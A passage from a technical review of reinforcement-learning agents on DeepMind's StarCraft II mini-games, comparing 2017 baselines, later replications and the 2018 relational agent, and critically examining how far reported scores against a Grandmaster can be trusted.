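A separate experiment in the same paper also supports keeping the resolution. Vinyals and colleagues trained both kinds of network to predict what people did in recorded matches. Both predicted the type of action correctly about 38 per cent of the time. But FullyConv, which keeps the resolution, predicted the exact screen position correctly 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for Atari-net.

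The third network, FullyConv LSTM, adds a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one step to the next. Atari-net and FullyConv respond only to the current observation, but FullyConv LSTM could in principle learn to keep track of where it has looked and which orders it has given.

### Two ways of playing at random

Vinyals and colleagues also measured how well an agent could play without learning, using a random policy that picks uniformly among the available actions at every step. Its score shows how often an agent that has just started training will find a reward by chance.

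The second baseline, random search, generates many FullyConv networks with random weights, runs each for 20 episodes without training, and keeps the one with the highest average score. The settings make each network almost always take the same action in the same situation.

On MoveToBeacon, the random policy reaches one beacon on average, while random search reaches 25, almost as many as a person. The random policy gives the marine a new destination before it has arrived at the last one. Random search tries many random networks, and a few of them happen to give the beacon's position the highest score, so they send the marine there every time. A good score on MoveToBeacon therefore takes almost no learning.

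### The set-up

Vinyals and colleagues ran 100 experiments for each method, with settings drawn at random. The main setting was the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update and ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001. Each run lasted 600 million agent steps, or 4.8 billion game updates. That is about nine and a half years of continuous play at normal speed, enough for 2.5 million episodes of a two-minute mini-game or 333,000 of BuildMarines. Ring, who replicated the experiment for a bachelor's thesis in 2018, estimated that repeating it in full would take over five million processor hours.

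Two people played the same mini-games for comparison. One was a DeepMind game tester, whom Vinyals and colleagues rate as a novice, and the other was a player in Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league. Because only one person played at each level, the human scores are rough reference points.

The table gives average scores. For the trained networks, these come from the best of the 100 runs, so a typical run did worse.

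| Mini-game | Random policy | Random search | Atari-net | FullyConv | FullyConv LSTM | Novice tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 1 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | 17 | 32 | 96 | 103 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 4 | 21 | 49 | 45 | 44 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | 1 | 51 | 101 | 100 | 98 | 41 | 215 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 23 | 55 | 81 | 62 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
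| CollectMineralsAndGas | 12 | 2,318 | 3,356 | 3,978 | 3,351 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | <1 | 8 | <1 | 3 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

### Where the agents did well and badly

The agents' best result against a person was on DefeatRoaches, where all three networks scored about 100 and the tester scored 41. At the break-even rate of 35 points a wave, the tester beat little more than one wave, the agents about three, and the Grandmaster about six. Random search also beat the tester, with 51, which makes the agents' result less impressive. Ring suspects that the best strategy is to draw out and defeat a few roaches at a time, which the agents did not discover.

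On FindAndDefeatZerglings the agents matched the tester and reached up to 80 per cent of the Grandmaster's score. The network with memory scored lowest of the three, although memory ought to help most in a search. The agents may have found a way to search without it. Ring's agent, which also had no memory, learned to move its marines along a path that covered the whole map.

CollectMineralShards showed how hard it is to control two units with one cursor. The best agent scored 104 points and the Grandmaster 177. According to Ring, the replicated agent never learned to send the two marines in different directions.

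The agents did far worse on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings, scoring at most 96 points, while both human players scored more than 700. The marines have to split up to limit the damage from exploding banelings, but Ring's agent learned only some simple splits at the start of the fight.

An agent's best episode could score far above its average. On DefeatRoaches, FullyConv LSTM averaged only 98 but once scored 373, more than the Grandmaster's best of 363. Averages are the fairer comparison, because an agent that plays hundreds of thousands of episodes or more will have some very lucky ones.

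No network was best at everything. Vinyals and colleagues judged the fully convolutional agents the strongest overall, but were somewhat surprised by how well Atari-net did in combat. One possible reason is that FullyConv's filters are small. It applies a 5 by 5 filter and then a 3 by 3 one, so the score of each click depends only on a patch 7 positions wide and on non-spatial information. The network can recognise a roach and click on it, but it can't take into account a marine on the other side of the screen. Atari-net loses exact positions but combines information from the whole screen before it acts.

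### Repeating the experiment

Some of these scores held up better than others when researchers trained similar agents again. DeepMind did so within months, in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), to test whether better tuning would help. It trained 30 agents at once on each of six mini-games, using networks without memory. In one version, the agents had different learning rates and never interacted. In the other, the weaker agents periodically copied the weights and learning rates of stronger ones, and the algorithm then varied the copied learning rates.

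Ring had to rebuild FullyConv from its description because DeepMind had not released the agents' code. To save computing time, Ring used 16 by 16 grids, which have 256 places to click instead of 4,096. Ring also stopped training once an agent matched DeepMind's score, so the results show that the score could be matched but not how much higher the agent could have scored.

| Mini-game | FullyConv, August 2017 | 30 separate agents, November 2017 | 30 agents with copying, November 2017 | Ring, 2018 |
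|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 26 | – | – | 26.3 |
| CollectMineralShards | 103 | 93.7 | 100.5 | 106 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 45 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 43 |
| DefeatRoaches | 100 | 121.8 | 131.5 | 147 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 62 | 94.6 | 124.7 | 230 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | 3,978 | 3,345.8 | 3,345.3 | 3,340 |
| BuildMarines | 3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Scores are stable in the mini-games that test moving and searching but vary a lot in those that test combat. Ring's agent scored 230 against zerglings and banelings, nearly four times DeepMind's original score for the same design, but with a standard deviation of 106. Better tuning raised the average over the six mini-games only from 36 to 39 per cent of human performance, so a badly chosen learning rate was not what held the agents back.

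### Leaving the workers to mine

Five agents scored within half a per cent of each other on CollectMineralsAndGas, even though their networks, tuning and grid sizes differed. Atari-net got 3,356, FullyConv LSTM 3,351, DeepMind's two later versions about 3,345, and Ring's agent 3,340.

In the original experiment, only the best FullyConv agent learned to train more workers and send them to mine, and it earned about 19 per cent more than the other agents. The others had almost certainly all found the same policy, which is to let the starting workers mine and do nothing else. Ring describes the replicated agent doing this. The Grandmaster earned more than twice as much as the agents that used this policy.

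Leaving the workers to mine without giving any orders is a local optimum. Any small change to this policy lowers the score, although a large change would raise it a lot. An exploring agent's clumsy orders keep interrupting the mining, and the random policy, which gives orders constantly, gathers only 12 units of resources in seven minutes. A3C therefore learns first that giving fewer orders raises its score, and once it gives none, it can never find out how much an extra worker would add. The entropy bonus is supposed to prevent this, but it only makes the agent try more individual actions, and benefiting from a new worker takes several correct actions in a row. The same agents also learned to give no orders in the full game when DeepMind rewarded them with the game's running score.

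### Why BuildMarines was so hard

In BuildMarines, the agents earned nothing until they had completed every step needed to produce a first marine, so they had no mediocre policy to settle for. The random policy averaged less than one marine per episode, so a new agent had very few successes to learn from.

When a marine did appear, A3C had trouble crediting the right decisions. An episode has 1,800 decisions, and a reward directly affects only decisions in the same stretch of 40. A supply depot ordered before that stretch gets no credit until the critic has learned that a base with a depot is worth more than one without, which takes many examples of depots that led to marines.

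Random search averaged 8 marines, more than any of the trained networks. It probably did well for the same reason as on MoveToBeacon. A3C starts with a policy that varies its actions and relies on some of them leading to a reward, which rarely happens when the reward requires a long sequence. Random search tests one fixed behaviour at a time over thousands of decisions. The map permits only the few kinds of action that the task needs, so some random networks will happen to repeat a useful cycle of them. But random search can't improve on what it finds, and 8 marines is only 6 per cent of the Grandmaster's score.

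Vinyals and colleagues trained the same kinds of network to imitate recorded human matches. In full matches, these networks produced more units than any of the reinforcement learning agents did in BuildMarines, even though a full match offers far more ways to go wrong. The network designs were therefore probably not the main obstacle. They could represent a policy for producing an army, but the reinforcement learning agents had not found one in 600 million steps of trial and error.

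## How did later agents reach expert scores, and what produced the gains?

In June 2018, ten months after the mini-games were released, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind published an agent that beat the Grandmaster's average score on four of the seven. Their "relational" agent uses self-attention, which compares every part of the screen with every other part. But they also trained a control agent without self-attention, and it achieved nearly all of the same gains. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes, such as a newer learning algorithm and almost 17 times as much training. Researchers with less computing power scored far lower, but some of their experiments help explain DeepMind's results.

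### Turning the screen into entities

A marine's best target depends on which roaches are within range and which one the other marines are shooting. FullyConv could make little use of these relations between units because it scored each click from a small patch of the screen.

The relational agent first divides its observations into entities. The feature layers don't list units, so Zambaldi and colleagues assumed only that an entity is whatever occupies a particular place. Convolutional layers shrink the screen and the minimap to 8 by 8 grids, and the network stacks the two. Each of the 64 resulting cells is an entity, represented by a list of numbers that describes what is there.

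An entity in this sense is a grid cell, not a single unit. The screen is 24 game units wide, so each cell is three game units wide, and four marines could stand side by side in it. Nine marines in a tight group might share one cell, while many other cells are empty ground. Stacking the grids also repeats FullyConv's flaw of lining up the screen with the minimap.

### Comparing every pair

Self-attention updates each entity with information from all the others. The formula is

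A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each entity's list of numbers by three sets of learned weights, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value.

- Q contains the queries, one row per entity. A query represents what kind of information is relevant to that entity.
- K contains the keys. A key represents what the entity has to offer to others.
- QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key. With 64 entities this gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, one for each ordered pair, and a high score means a good match.
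- d is the length of a key, here 32.
- Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total.
- V contains the values, the information that the entities pass on.
- A is the result. It gives each entity a weighted average of all the values.

Suppose a marine's cell can draw information from only three entities, and that after division by √d its scores are 2 for a cell with a wounded roach, 1 for a cell with a healthy roach and 0 for a patch of empty ground. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the marine's cell receives mostly information about the wounded roach, however far away it is.

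Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. The network rescales the queries and keys so that their numbers have a typical size of 1. Before the division, the score of two unrelated entities is then typically about √32, or 5.7, above or below zero. Without the division, softmax would turn a difference of 5.7 into weights of about 300 to 1, and nearly all the information would come from a single entity.

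The network can run several of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Each comparison is called a head, and one head might learn to link marines to targets while another links marines to each other. The network can also repeat the process in several blocks. After one block, a marine's cell has information about a nearby roach, and after a second it can also have information about what was near that roach. Zambaldi and colleagues tried one or three heads and one, three or five blocks.

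### Why the agent needed a memory

Self-attention relates things visible at the same moment, but the feature layers don't show which orders the agent has already given. Zambaldi and colleagues found that an agent without this information tends to send a marine along the same path again instead of moving on to its next action.

They therefore placed a convolutional LSTM before the attention blocks. An ordinary LSTM carries a single list of numbers from step to step. The convolutional version carries a list for each cell of the spatial grid, so the network can retain information about particular locations. The network also receives its own last action as an input.

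Zambaldi and colleagues call the memory critical but give no scores for an agent without it. Memory alone can't explain the gains over the 2017 agents, since one of the three original networks also had an LSTM and was no better overall than the other two.

### What the agents scored

The table compares the two 2018 agents with the best trained network of August 2017 on each mini-game. The last column shows how much of the relational agent's improvement the control agent also made.

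| Mini-game | Best network, 2017 | Control agent | Relational agent | Grandmaster | Gain made without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 26 | 27 | 27 | 28 | All |
| CollectMineralShards | 104 | 187 | 196 | 177 | 90% |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 49 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 92% |
| DefeatRoaches | 101 | 295 | 303 | 215 | 96% |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 96 | 602 | 736 | 727 | 79% |
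| CollectMineralsAndGas | 3,978 | 5,055 | 4,906 | 7,566 | All |
| BuildMarines | 6 | 120 | 123 | 133 | 97% |

Scores on BuildMarines improved the most in relative terms, and both agents reached at least 90 per cent of the Grandmaster's score. On CollectMineralsAndGas, the relational agent reached only 65 per cent of the Grandmaster's score. Leaving the starting workers to mine without any orders scores about 3,340, so both agents had learned to improve on that, but they still gathered far less than a good player.

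Zambaldi and colleagues write that the relational agent did as well as or better than the control agent on every mini-game, but in their own results the control agent scored 149 points higher on CollectMineralsAndGas. The blogger yobibyte, in notes on the paper, wished for standard errors alongside the averages, which come from 30 episodes per mini-game. Without them, it is hard to know whether a lead of 62 to 61 reflects a real difference between the agents.

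Attention made the clearest difference on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings, where the relational agent outscored the Grandmaster and the control agent scored well below the Grandmaster. This is plausible because the marines have to spread out, and the right place for each depends on where the other marines and the banelings are.

### Why the control agent did so well

The control agent has the same inputs, memory and outputs as the relational agent, but uses twelve convolutional layers instead of attention blocks. Each layer relates only neighbouring cells, but after all twelve, information can cross the entire 8 by 8 grid. Both 2018 agents therefore overcame FullyConv's narrow view, and the control agent did so without attention.

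They also dropped FullyConv's main advantage, its full-resolution grid. Both compress the screen to 8 by 8 cells, then expand the result to 32 by 32 positions to choose where to click. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, which can encode roughly where in the cell something is. Keeping the grid at full resolution apparently mattered less than the 2017 experiments suggested.

Attention helped much more in Box-World, a puzzle that Zambaldi and colleagues designed to test reasoning about relations. The agent moves around a 12-by-12 grid, picks up coloured keys and opens boxes with locks of the same colour. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Each key works only once, so using it on the wrong box can make the gem unreachable. Agents with attention solved more than 98 per cent of the levels, compared with less than 75 per cent for the control agents.

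The gap grew on levels that differed from those in training. All the agents had trained on levels with solutions of up to four boxes. When the solution took six, eight or ten boxes, the relational agent still solved more than 88 per cent of the levels, while the control agent solved 5 per cent with six boxes and none with eight or ten. When the solution required key and lock combinations that had never been part of a solution in training, the relational agent solved 97 per cent of the levels and the control agent 13 per cent.

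The mini-games probably benefit less from attention because they rarely require this kind of matching. A Box-World agent has to find the one lock in the room that fits its key, whereas a marine can shoot any roach. A sensible choice of target depends mostly on distance and on what the rest of the group is doing.

### What else changed after 2017

Zambaldi and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2017 agents to a better learning algorithm, better tuning, longer training, a better network and a different way of choosing actions. They didn't remove these changes one at a time, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other studies provide some evidence.

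The new algorithm was IMPALA (Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture). In A3C, each copy of the game computes its own updates to the network. In IMPALA, the copies only play and send records of their play to one central learner, which processes them in batches on a graphics processor. DeepMind used 100 copies. The learner has usually changed the policy by the time a record arrives, so it corrects for the difference. If the old policy chose an action 50 per cent of the time and the new one would choose it 25 per cent of the time, the learner gives that experience half the weight.

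Dainese (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for StarCraft II Learning Environment*, trained IMPALA agents on four of the easier mini-games with 20 processor cores, one graphics processor and up to 72 hours of computing time. The best of five runs beat the best of DeepMind's 100 runs from 2017 on two of the mini-games and scored slightly lower on the other two. Dainese used about a hundredth as many training steps, which suggests that the algorithm made a large difference, although other parts of the set-up may also have helped.

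The effect of tuning is harder to assess. DeepMind's *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* had already shown that a better learning rate alone did little for the 2017 agents. But the 2018 agents differed in two settings that affect the problems described in the last section. They learned from stretches of 80 decisions instead of 40, so a reward could directly reinforce decisions made up to 40 seconds earlier at normal game speed. Zambaldi and colleagues also tried entropy bonuses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, whereas the 2017 agents always used 0.001. They gradually reduced the bonus during training so that an agent could explore widely at first and stop experimenting later.

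Each 2018 agent trained for 10 billion steps, compared with 600 million in 2017. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 100 runs of 10 billion steps on a single mini-game amount to more than 10,500 years of play. At the 2017 length, 100 runs amount to about 630 years.

How the agents chose actions probably mattered less. Unlike the 2017 agents, the 2018 agents chose an action's arguments based on its function. Kanervisto and colleagues tested this change on four mini-games, using IMPALA and the control agent's network, and saw no significant improvement. Their agents trained for a limited time and learned only simple behaviour, switching between a few actions. Kanervisto and colleagues believe this change could still help agents that use a larger range of actions.

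They found a much larger effect from masking unavailable actions. Masking was crucial on BuildMarines and helped a lot on CollectMineralsAndGas, but made no difference on CollectMineralShards or DefeatRoaches. Removing every action that the task doesn't need improved the final score on BuildMarines, sped up learning on CollectMineralsAndGas, and did nothing for the other two. Masking can't account for the gains of 2018, because the 2017 agents already used it. But these results fit the view that the two economic mini-games are hard mainly because an agent has to find a few useful actions among many useless ones.

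### More marines than in training

An agent that treats its marines as separate units should still perform well when given more of them. Zambaldi and colleagues tested this on CollectMineralShards by taking agents trained with two marines and giving them one, three, four, five or ten without further training.

The best relational agent handled the change better than the control agents. But the results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The advantage also shrank with larger networks, which Zambaldi and colleagues suspect were more prone to memorising the training conditions. They concluded only that the question needs more work.

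This result is much weaker than the one from Box-World. The single cursor may be part of the reason, since a policy trained to alternate between two marines was never trained to switch among ten, even if the network detects all ten on the screen.

### Training on a laptop

Few researchers had the computing power for runs of 10 billion steps. After replicating the 2017 experiment, Ring developed the code into *Reaver* (2018), a software framework for people with a single computer. It uses A2C, the synchronous version of A3C, and copies FullyConv's design as closely as the hardware allowed. The table shows its average scores over 100 episodes and its training times on a laptop with a four-core processor and a modest graphics card.

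| Mini-game | FullyConv, 2017 | Reaver | Training steps (millions) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 26 | 26.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| CollectMineralShards | 103 | 102.8 | 74.8 | 50 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 45 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 20 |
| DefeatRoaches | 100 | 72.5 | 172.8 | 150 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 62 | 56.8 | 10.5 | 15 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | 3,978 | 2,267.5 | 16.9 | 10 |

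On CollectMineralShards, Reaver matched DeepMind's score with an eighth of the training steps. On CollectMineralsAndGas, it scored well below the 3,340 that an agent gets by giving no orders, and even its best episode reached only 3,320. Ring gives no score for BuildMarines.

Ring aimed to show that the agents could learn, and spent little time tuning them. Some adjustment and a switch to the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm still cut the training needed for MoveToBeacon from about 4 million steps to 102,000. Ring no longer maintains the project.

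Palenicek, Hussing and Meister, three students at TU Darmstadt, got similar results. In *pysc2 rl agents*, they report average scores of 26 on MoveToBeacon and 45 on FindAndDefeatZerglings, the same as DeepMind's, and 97 on CollectMineralShards, compared with DeepMind's 103. MoveToBeacon took 8,000 episodes and FindAndDefeatZerglings took 450,000.

Alghanem and P G had even less computing power, running 4 to 16 copies of the game at once. Their best single-episode scores were 73 on CollectMineralShards, 54 on DefeatRoaches and 130 on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings. On BuildMarines, they ran out of storage after 4,000 episodes. By then, the agent had learned only to send some workers to the minerals and had never built a marine.

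A network first trained on DefeatRoaches learned CollectMineralShards substantially faster than the same network starting from scratch. Both tasks require the agent to select marines and send them to a point on the screen, which the pre-trained network had already learned to do.

In another experiment, Alghanem and P G moved a network trained on FindAndDefeatZerglings to DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings. It had learned to keep its marines together, which worked fairly well at first. Its scores fell when it began trying to split them up, then rose again as it got better at this. Alghanem and P G call transfer the most important breakthrough of their project. However, the agent trained from scratch in this experiment had a different network, so the earlier training may not explain the whole difference between the two.

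### Rewards for steps along the way

Two research groups tried to make BuildMarines easier to learn by also rewarding the steps that lead to the first marine.

One group, mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave an agent a list of instructions in plain English, such as "build a supply depot". The agent got an extra reward whenever it completed an instruction, and then moved on to the next. To recognise when this had happened, it needed a way to compare a sentence with a state of the game. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, trained a network that turns both into lists of 256 numbers. For each pair of a state and a command, training reduces the error

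(‖X_s − X_c‖ − y)²

where X_s is the list for the state, X_c is the list for the command, and ‖X_s − X_c‖ is the distance between them. The target y is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. After training, a small distance means that the agent has carried out the command.

Waytowich and colleagues generated the training data by running an agent that acted at random and labelling what it had done with hand-written rules. For example, if supply depots covered more of the screen than before, the agent was labelled as having built one. The researchers collected 10,000 matching states for each of five commands, along with mismatched pairs and states that fitted no command.

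The follow-up study, *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, compared three A3C agents over 90 million steps with a reduced set of actions. The agent with no extra rewards ended at around 5 marines, close to DeepMind's 2017 result. The language-guided agent averaged more than 30, as did a third agent that received its extra rewards directly from the hand-written rules, without any language. The third agent learned faster at first, but the language-guided agent overtook it after about 70 million steps.

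Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding the intermediate steps, and language added little to the score. Using language also saved no programming here, because the researchers needed the hand-written rules to produce the training data. Its potential advantage is flexibility, since an agent trained with differently worded commands that the language network had never seen still averaged 25 to 30 marines.

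In this experiment, an agent given extra rewards could produce 30 marines with the old algorithm and less than a hundredth of DeepMind's 10 billion steps. The agent without extra rewards got worse during training, falling from 10–12 marines early on to about 5. Training the 2017 agents for longer would probably not have been enough to produce the 2018 gains, so the extra steps must have helped in combination with other changes.

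Xu and colleagues extended the idea by building a separate practice scenario for each step. Their agent first learned to build supply depots, then barracks, then marines with the buildings already in place, and finally played the full BuildMarines mini-game. It moved to the next scenario when its average score passed a threshold or when it had used up that scenario's share of 10 million training steps.

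The best of five agents averaged 6.7 marines after 3.4 million steps, slightly more than DeepMind's best network achieved in 2017 with 600 million steps, but fewer than the 8 marines of random search. The worst of the five averaged 0.1 because it never properly learned to build barracks. The researchers could see this directly from the agent's progress in each practice scenario, which is an advantage of the method.

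The same approach failed on CollectMineralsAndGas, averaging 478.5, about a seventh of what the starting workers would have gathered if the agent had done nothing. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the scale of the rewards, since collecting resources can bring thousands of points while building refineries brings fewer than a hundred. Their thresholds may also have contributed, because the agent stopped training on the full task once it averaged 500 and so had no chance to improve much beyond that.

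### Where the scores stand

The 2018 agents still appear to hold the highest published scores on the mini-games. Four of these scores are above the Grandmaster's. On MoveToBeacon, the best score is 27 against the Grandmaster's 28, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The best BuildMarines score is 123, or 92 per cent of the Grandmaster's. On CollectMineralsAndGas, the best is the control agent's 5,055, or 67 per cent of the Grandmaster's. Ring lists 5,055 as DeepMind's result for the game, as do Xu and colleagues, and both place it next to the relational agent's scores.

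Since 2020, researchers have mostly used the mini-games to test methods that need less computing power or to study one part of the game. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used BuildMarines to study the order in which a player should construct buildings, because that mini-game limits the available actions and technologies. Prins trained MicroStar, a much simplified relative of DeepMind's full-game program AlphaStar, on a consumer PC. MicroStar beat FullyConv's 2017 score on one of three combat mini-games.

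In March 2026, Panda and colleagues wrote that simple agents saturate performance in the mini-games, meaning they score too near the maximum for the tests to separate good methods from better ones. This holds for MoveToBeacon, which an agent can master in half an hour on a laptop, but not for the whole set. The agents that reached expert scores in combat needed billions of training steps, and small agents usually scored far lower. No published agent has come close to the Grandmaster on CollectMineralsAndGas, although AlphaStar has since managed much more complicated economies in full matches. That gap probably reflects a lack of attempts more than a limit of reinforcement learning.

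## How far can a mini-game score be trusted?

Every claim that a mini-game agent has matched or beaten an expert compares the agent with the same Grandmaster, whose scores Vinyals and colleagues published in 2017. Nobody knows how much a second Grandmaster's scores would have differed.

### What "above Grandmaster" means

The novice beat the Grandmaster on two of the seven mini-games, by 138 marines to 133 on BuildMarines and by 729 points to 727 on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings. The two-point lead is too small to matter, since the Grandmaster's best episode there scored 848 and the novice's best only 757. The BuildMarines result is harder to dismiss. Players reach Grandmaster by winning matches, which takes scouting, a good choice of army and quick reactions to an opponent. BuildMarines needs none of these skills and rewards a fixed routine of mining, building and training, which the novice,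 a DeepMind game tester, may have practised more.

The Grandmaster may also have played some mini-games only once. On four of them, the player's average score is the same as the best score. Several attempts at MoveToBeacon could all have scored 28, but several attempts at CollectMineralsAndGas are unlikely to have all scored 7,566. The agents had thousands or millions of episodes to practise.

"Above Grandmaster" means that an agent's average beat one strong player's score, which may come from very few attempts. The relational agent's lead on DefeatRoaches, 303 points to the Grandmaster's 215, is large enough to be impressive anyway, but its 62 to 61 on FindAndDefeatZerglings is effectively a tie.

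"Human level" is even vaguer. On DefeatRoaches, the 2017 agents scored more than twice the novice's 41 but less than half the grandmaster's score.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A point is worth something different in each mini-game, so researchers often normalise scores:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (Grandmaster − random)

The normalised score is 0 per cent for the random policy and 100 per cent for the Grandmaster. On CollectMineralShards, the relational agent gets (196 − 17) / (177 − 17) = 112 per cent. The table gives normalised scores for both agents that Zambaldi and colleagues trained, for Ring's laptop agent and for the novice. It treats the random policy's score on BuildMarines, which was below 1, as zero.

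| Mini-game | *Reaver* (laptop) | Control agent | Relational agent | Novice tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 94% | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| CollectMineralShards | 54% | 106% | 112% | 73% |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 32% | 100% | 102% | 74% |
| DefeatRoaches | 33% | 137% | 141% | 19% |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 5% | 82% | 101% | 100% |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | 30% | 67% | 65% | 91% |
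| BuildMarines | – | 90% | 92% | 104% |

The relational agent averages 101 per cent of an expert's score over the seven mini-games, but you can't see its main weakness from that average. Its 141 per cent against roaches offsets its 65 per cent at running an economy.

Even 65 per cent overstates the relational agent's performance, because an agent that gives no orders gathers about 3,340. Doing nothing therefore accounts for 44 of the relational agent's 65 percentage points. If the scale started at 3,340 instead of 12, the relational agent would get (4,906 − 3,340) / (7,566 − 3,340) = 37 per cent and the novice 84 per cent.

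### Do simple agents saturate the mini-games?

Reaver, a simple agent that anyone could train on a laptop, comes close to the Grandmaster's score on MoveToBeacon. On the other five mini-games for which Ring reports a score, it gets 54 per cent or less of the Grandmaster's score. MicroStar, the small agent built by Prins, gets between 15 and 24 per cent on three combat mini-games.

The evidence that Panda and colleagues cite doesn't support the claim either. For SMAC, they cite three studies where many algorithms win nearly every battle. For the mini-games, they cite three papers as examples of research done with modest computing resources. One describes DeepMind's relational agent, which used an enormous amount of computing. In another, by Xu and colleagues, the best agent averaged 6.7 marines on BuildMarines.

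In 2019, *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* described BuildMarines as an open challenge for standard algorithms, more than a year after DeepMind's agent had averaged 123 marines. Whether a mini-game looks solved depends largely on the researcher's computing power.

The saturation claim is more convincing in a weaker form: among agents trained at DeepMind's scale, different methods now score about the same on most of the mini-games. The relational and control agents score within 6 percentage points of each other on every mini-game except DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings.

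A score that matches the Grandmaster's may still be below the maximum. Nobody has established the highest possible average on DefeatRoaches, and an agent that loses fewer marines per wave could presumably score well above 303. MoveToBeacon is the only mini-game that is clearly saturated.

### Best runs and best episodes

Vinyals and colleagues reported the best of 100 training runs for each network. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 100 runs would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five only 1.2. Dainese compared the best of five runs with Vinyals and colleagues' best of 100, so the comparison probably understates how good the newer agents were.

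The same problem may affect DeepMind's comparison of its own two agents. Zambaldi and colleagues tried two numbers of attention heads, three numbers of attention blocks, three entropy bonuses and two learning rates. With three random seeds for each combination, that makes 108 runs, which fits the "approximately 100" they report for each mini-game. The control agent has no attention heads or blocks to vary, so the same settings give it only 18 runs. If DeepMind published each agent's best run and did no extra runs for the control agent, the relational agent had six times as many chances of a lucky result.

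The best single episode is a much worse measure than the best run's average, especially on DefeatRoaches, where early luck can snowball.

| Player on DefeatRoaches | Average | Best episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 2017 | 51 | 241 |
| MicroStar | 53 | 252 |
| *Reaver* | 72.5 | 283 |
| FullyConv, 2017 | 100 | 355 |
| Grandmaster | 215 | 363 |

Each of these agents beat the Grandmaster's average in its best episode, even random search, which involves no training. Yet some published scores come from an agent's best episode. Alghanem and P G reported 130 on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings, but Prins estimates that their agent averaged about 70.

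### How many test episodes are enough?

An average score over n test episodes has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of single-episode scores. For *Reaver* on DefeatRoaches, s was 43.5. With the 30 test episodes that Zambaldi and colleagues used, the standard error would be 7.9 points for one agent's average and 11.2 for the difference between two agents' averages.

The relational agent's lead over the control agent on DefeatRoaches was 8 points, which could easily be chance. The control agent's lead of 149 on CollectMineralsAndGas could also easily be chance, since the same calculation gives a standard error of 126. The relational agent's lead of 134 on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings is much too large to explain by chance. MicroStar's scores on that mini-game had a standard deviation of 65, which would put the standard error of the difference at 17. These estimates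 use the spread of weaker agents' scores, and stronger agents' scores may vary more.

Prins criticises DeepMind for testing on so few episodes, about an hour of play after years of training, and ran 1,000 test episodes for MicroStar. That many episodes would cut the standard error from 7.9 to 1.4. But extra test episodes only make the score of one trained network more precise. To find out whether the method works reliably, a researcher has to repeat the training.

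### Counting the cost of training

Claims about efficiency need the same care. Prins reports that MicroStar beat FullyConv on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings after 7.5 days of game time, compared with 673 years for FullyConv, but the first figure covers one run and the second covers all 100 of DeepMind's runs. Prins calculates that one FullyConv run took about 2,460 days. MicroStar therefore used about 330 times less game time per run, which is still a big saving but far from the 33,000 times found by comparing 7.5 days with 673 years.

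A count of training steps also leaves out the researchers' prior knowledge, such as the sequence of subtasks that Xu and colleagues built into their practice scenarios for BuildMarines. They argue that StarCraft II has too many situations and actions for an agent to learn efficiently without such help. This is a reasonable way to train an agent, but it isn't comparable with a method that has to discover the sequence by itself.

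### Different controls for the same map

MicroStar played on DeepMind's maps with different controls. The 2017 agents gave about 180 commands a minute in total. MicroStar can give each marine up to 84 commands a minute, or 756 for a group of nine, and it doesn't have to select a marine first. It can send nine marines to nine places in a single decision, while an agent with a cursor needs 18 decisions.

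DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings rewards players for spreading their marines out quickly, and it is the only one of the three mini-games on which MicroStar beat FullyConv, by 131 to 62. The controls may account for much of that lead, but they clearly weren't enough for DefeatRoaches, where MicroStar scored about half as much as FullyConv.

Speed is less of a concern when comparing DeepMind's agents with the Grandmaster, because professionals are faster than the agents. The agents didn't win by issuing more commands, but they may have clicked more precisely than any person could.

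Researchers also allow their agents different sets of actions. Waytowich and colleagues cut the list for BuildMarines to the minimum that an agent reasonably needs. Zambaldi and colleagues state that they used the "full action set" for all seven mini-games, which is easy to misread for BuildMarines because the map itself permits only the actions that the task requires. The network had an output for every function in the interface, but DeepMind masked the ones unavailable on the map.

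The relational agent's 123 marines and the 6 marines built by the best network in 2017 are both results on a restricted task. The two scores can be compared with each other, but neither shows that an agent could learn to produce marines with every StarCraft II action available.

### Training and testing on the same map

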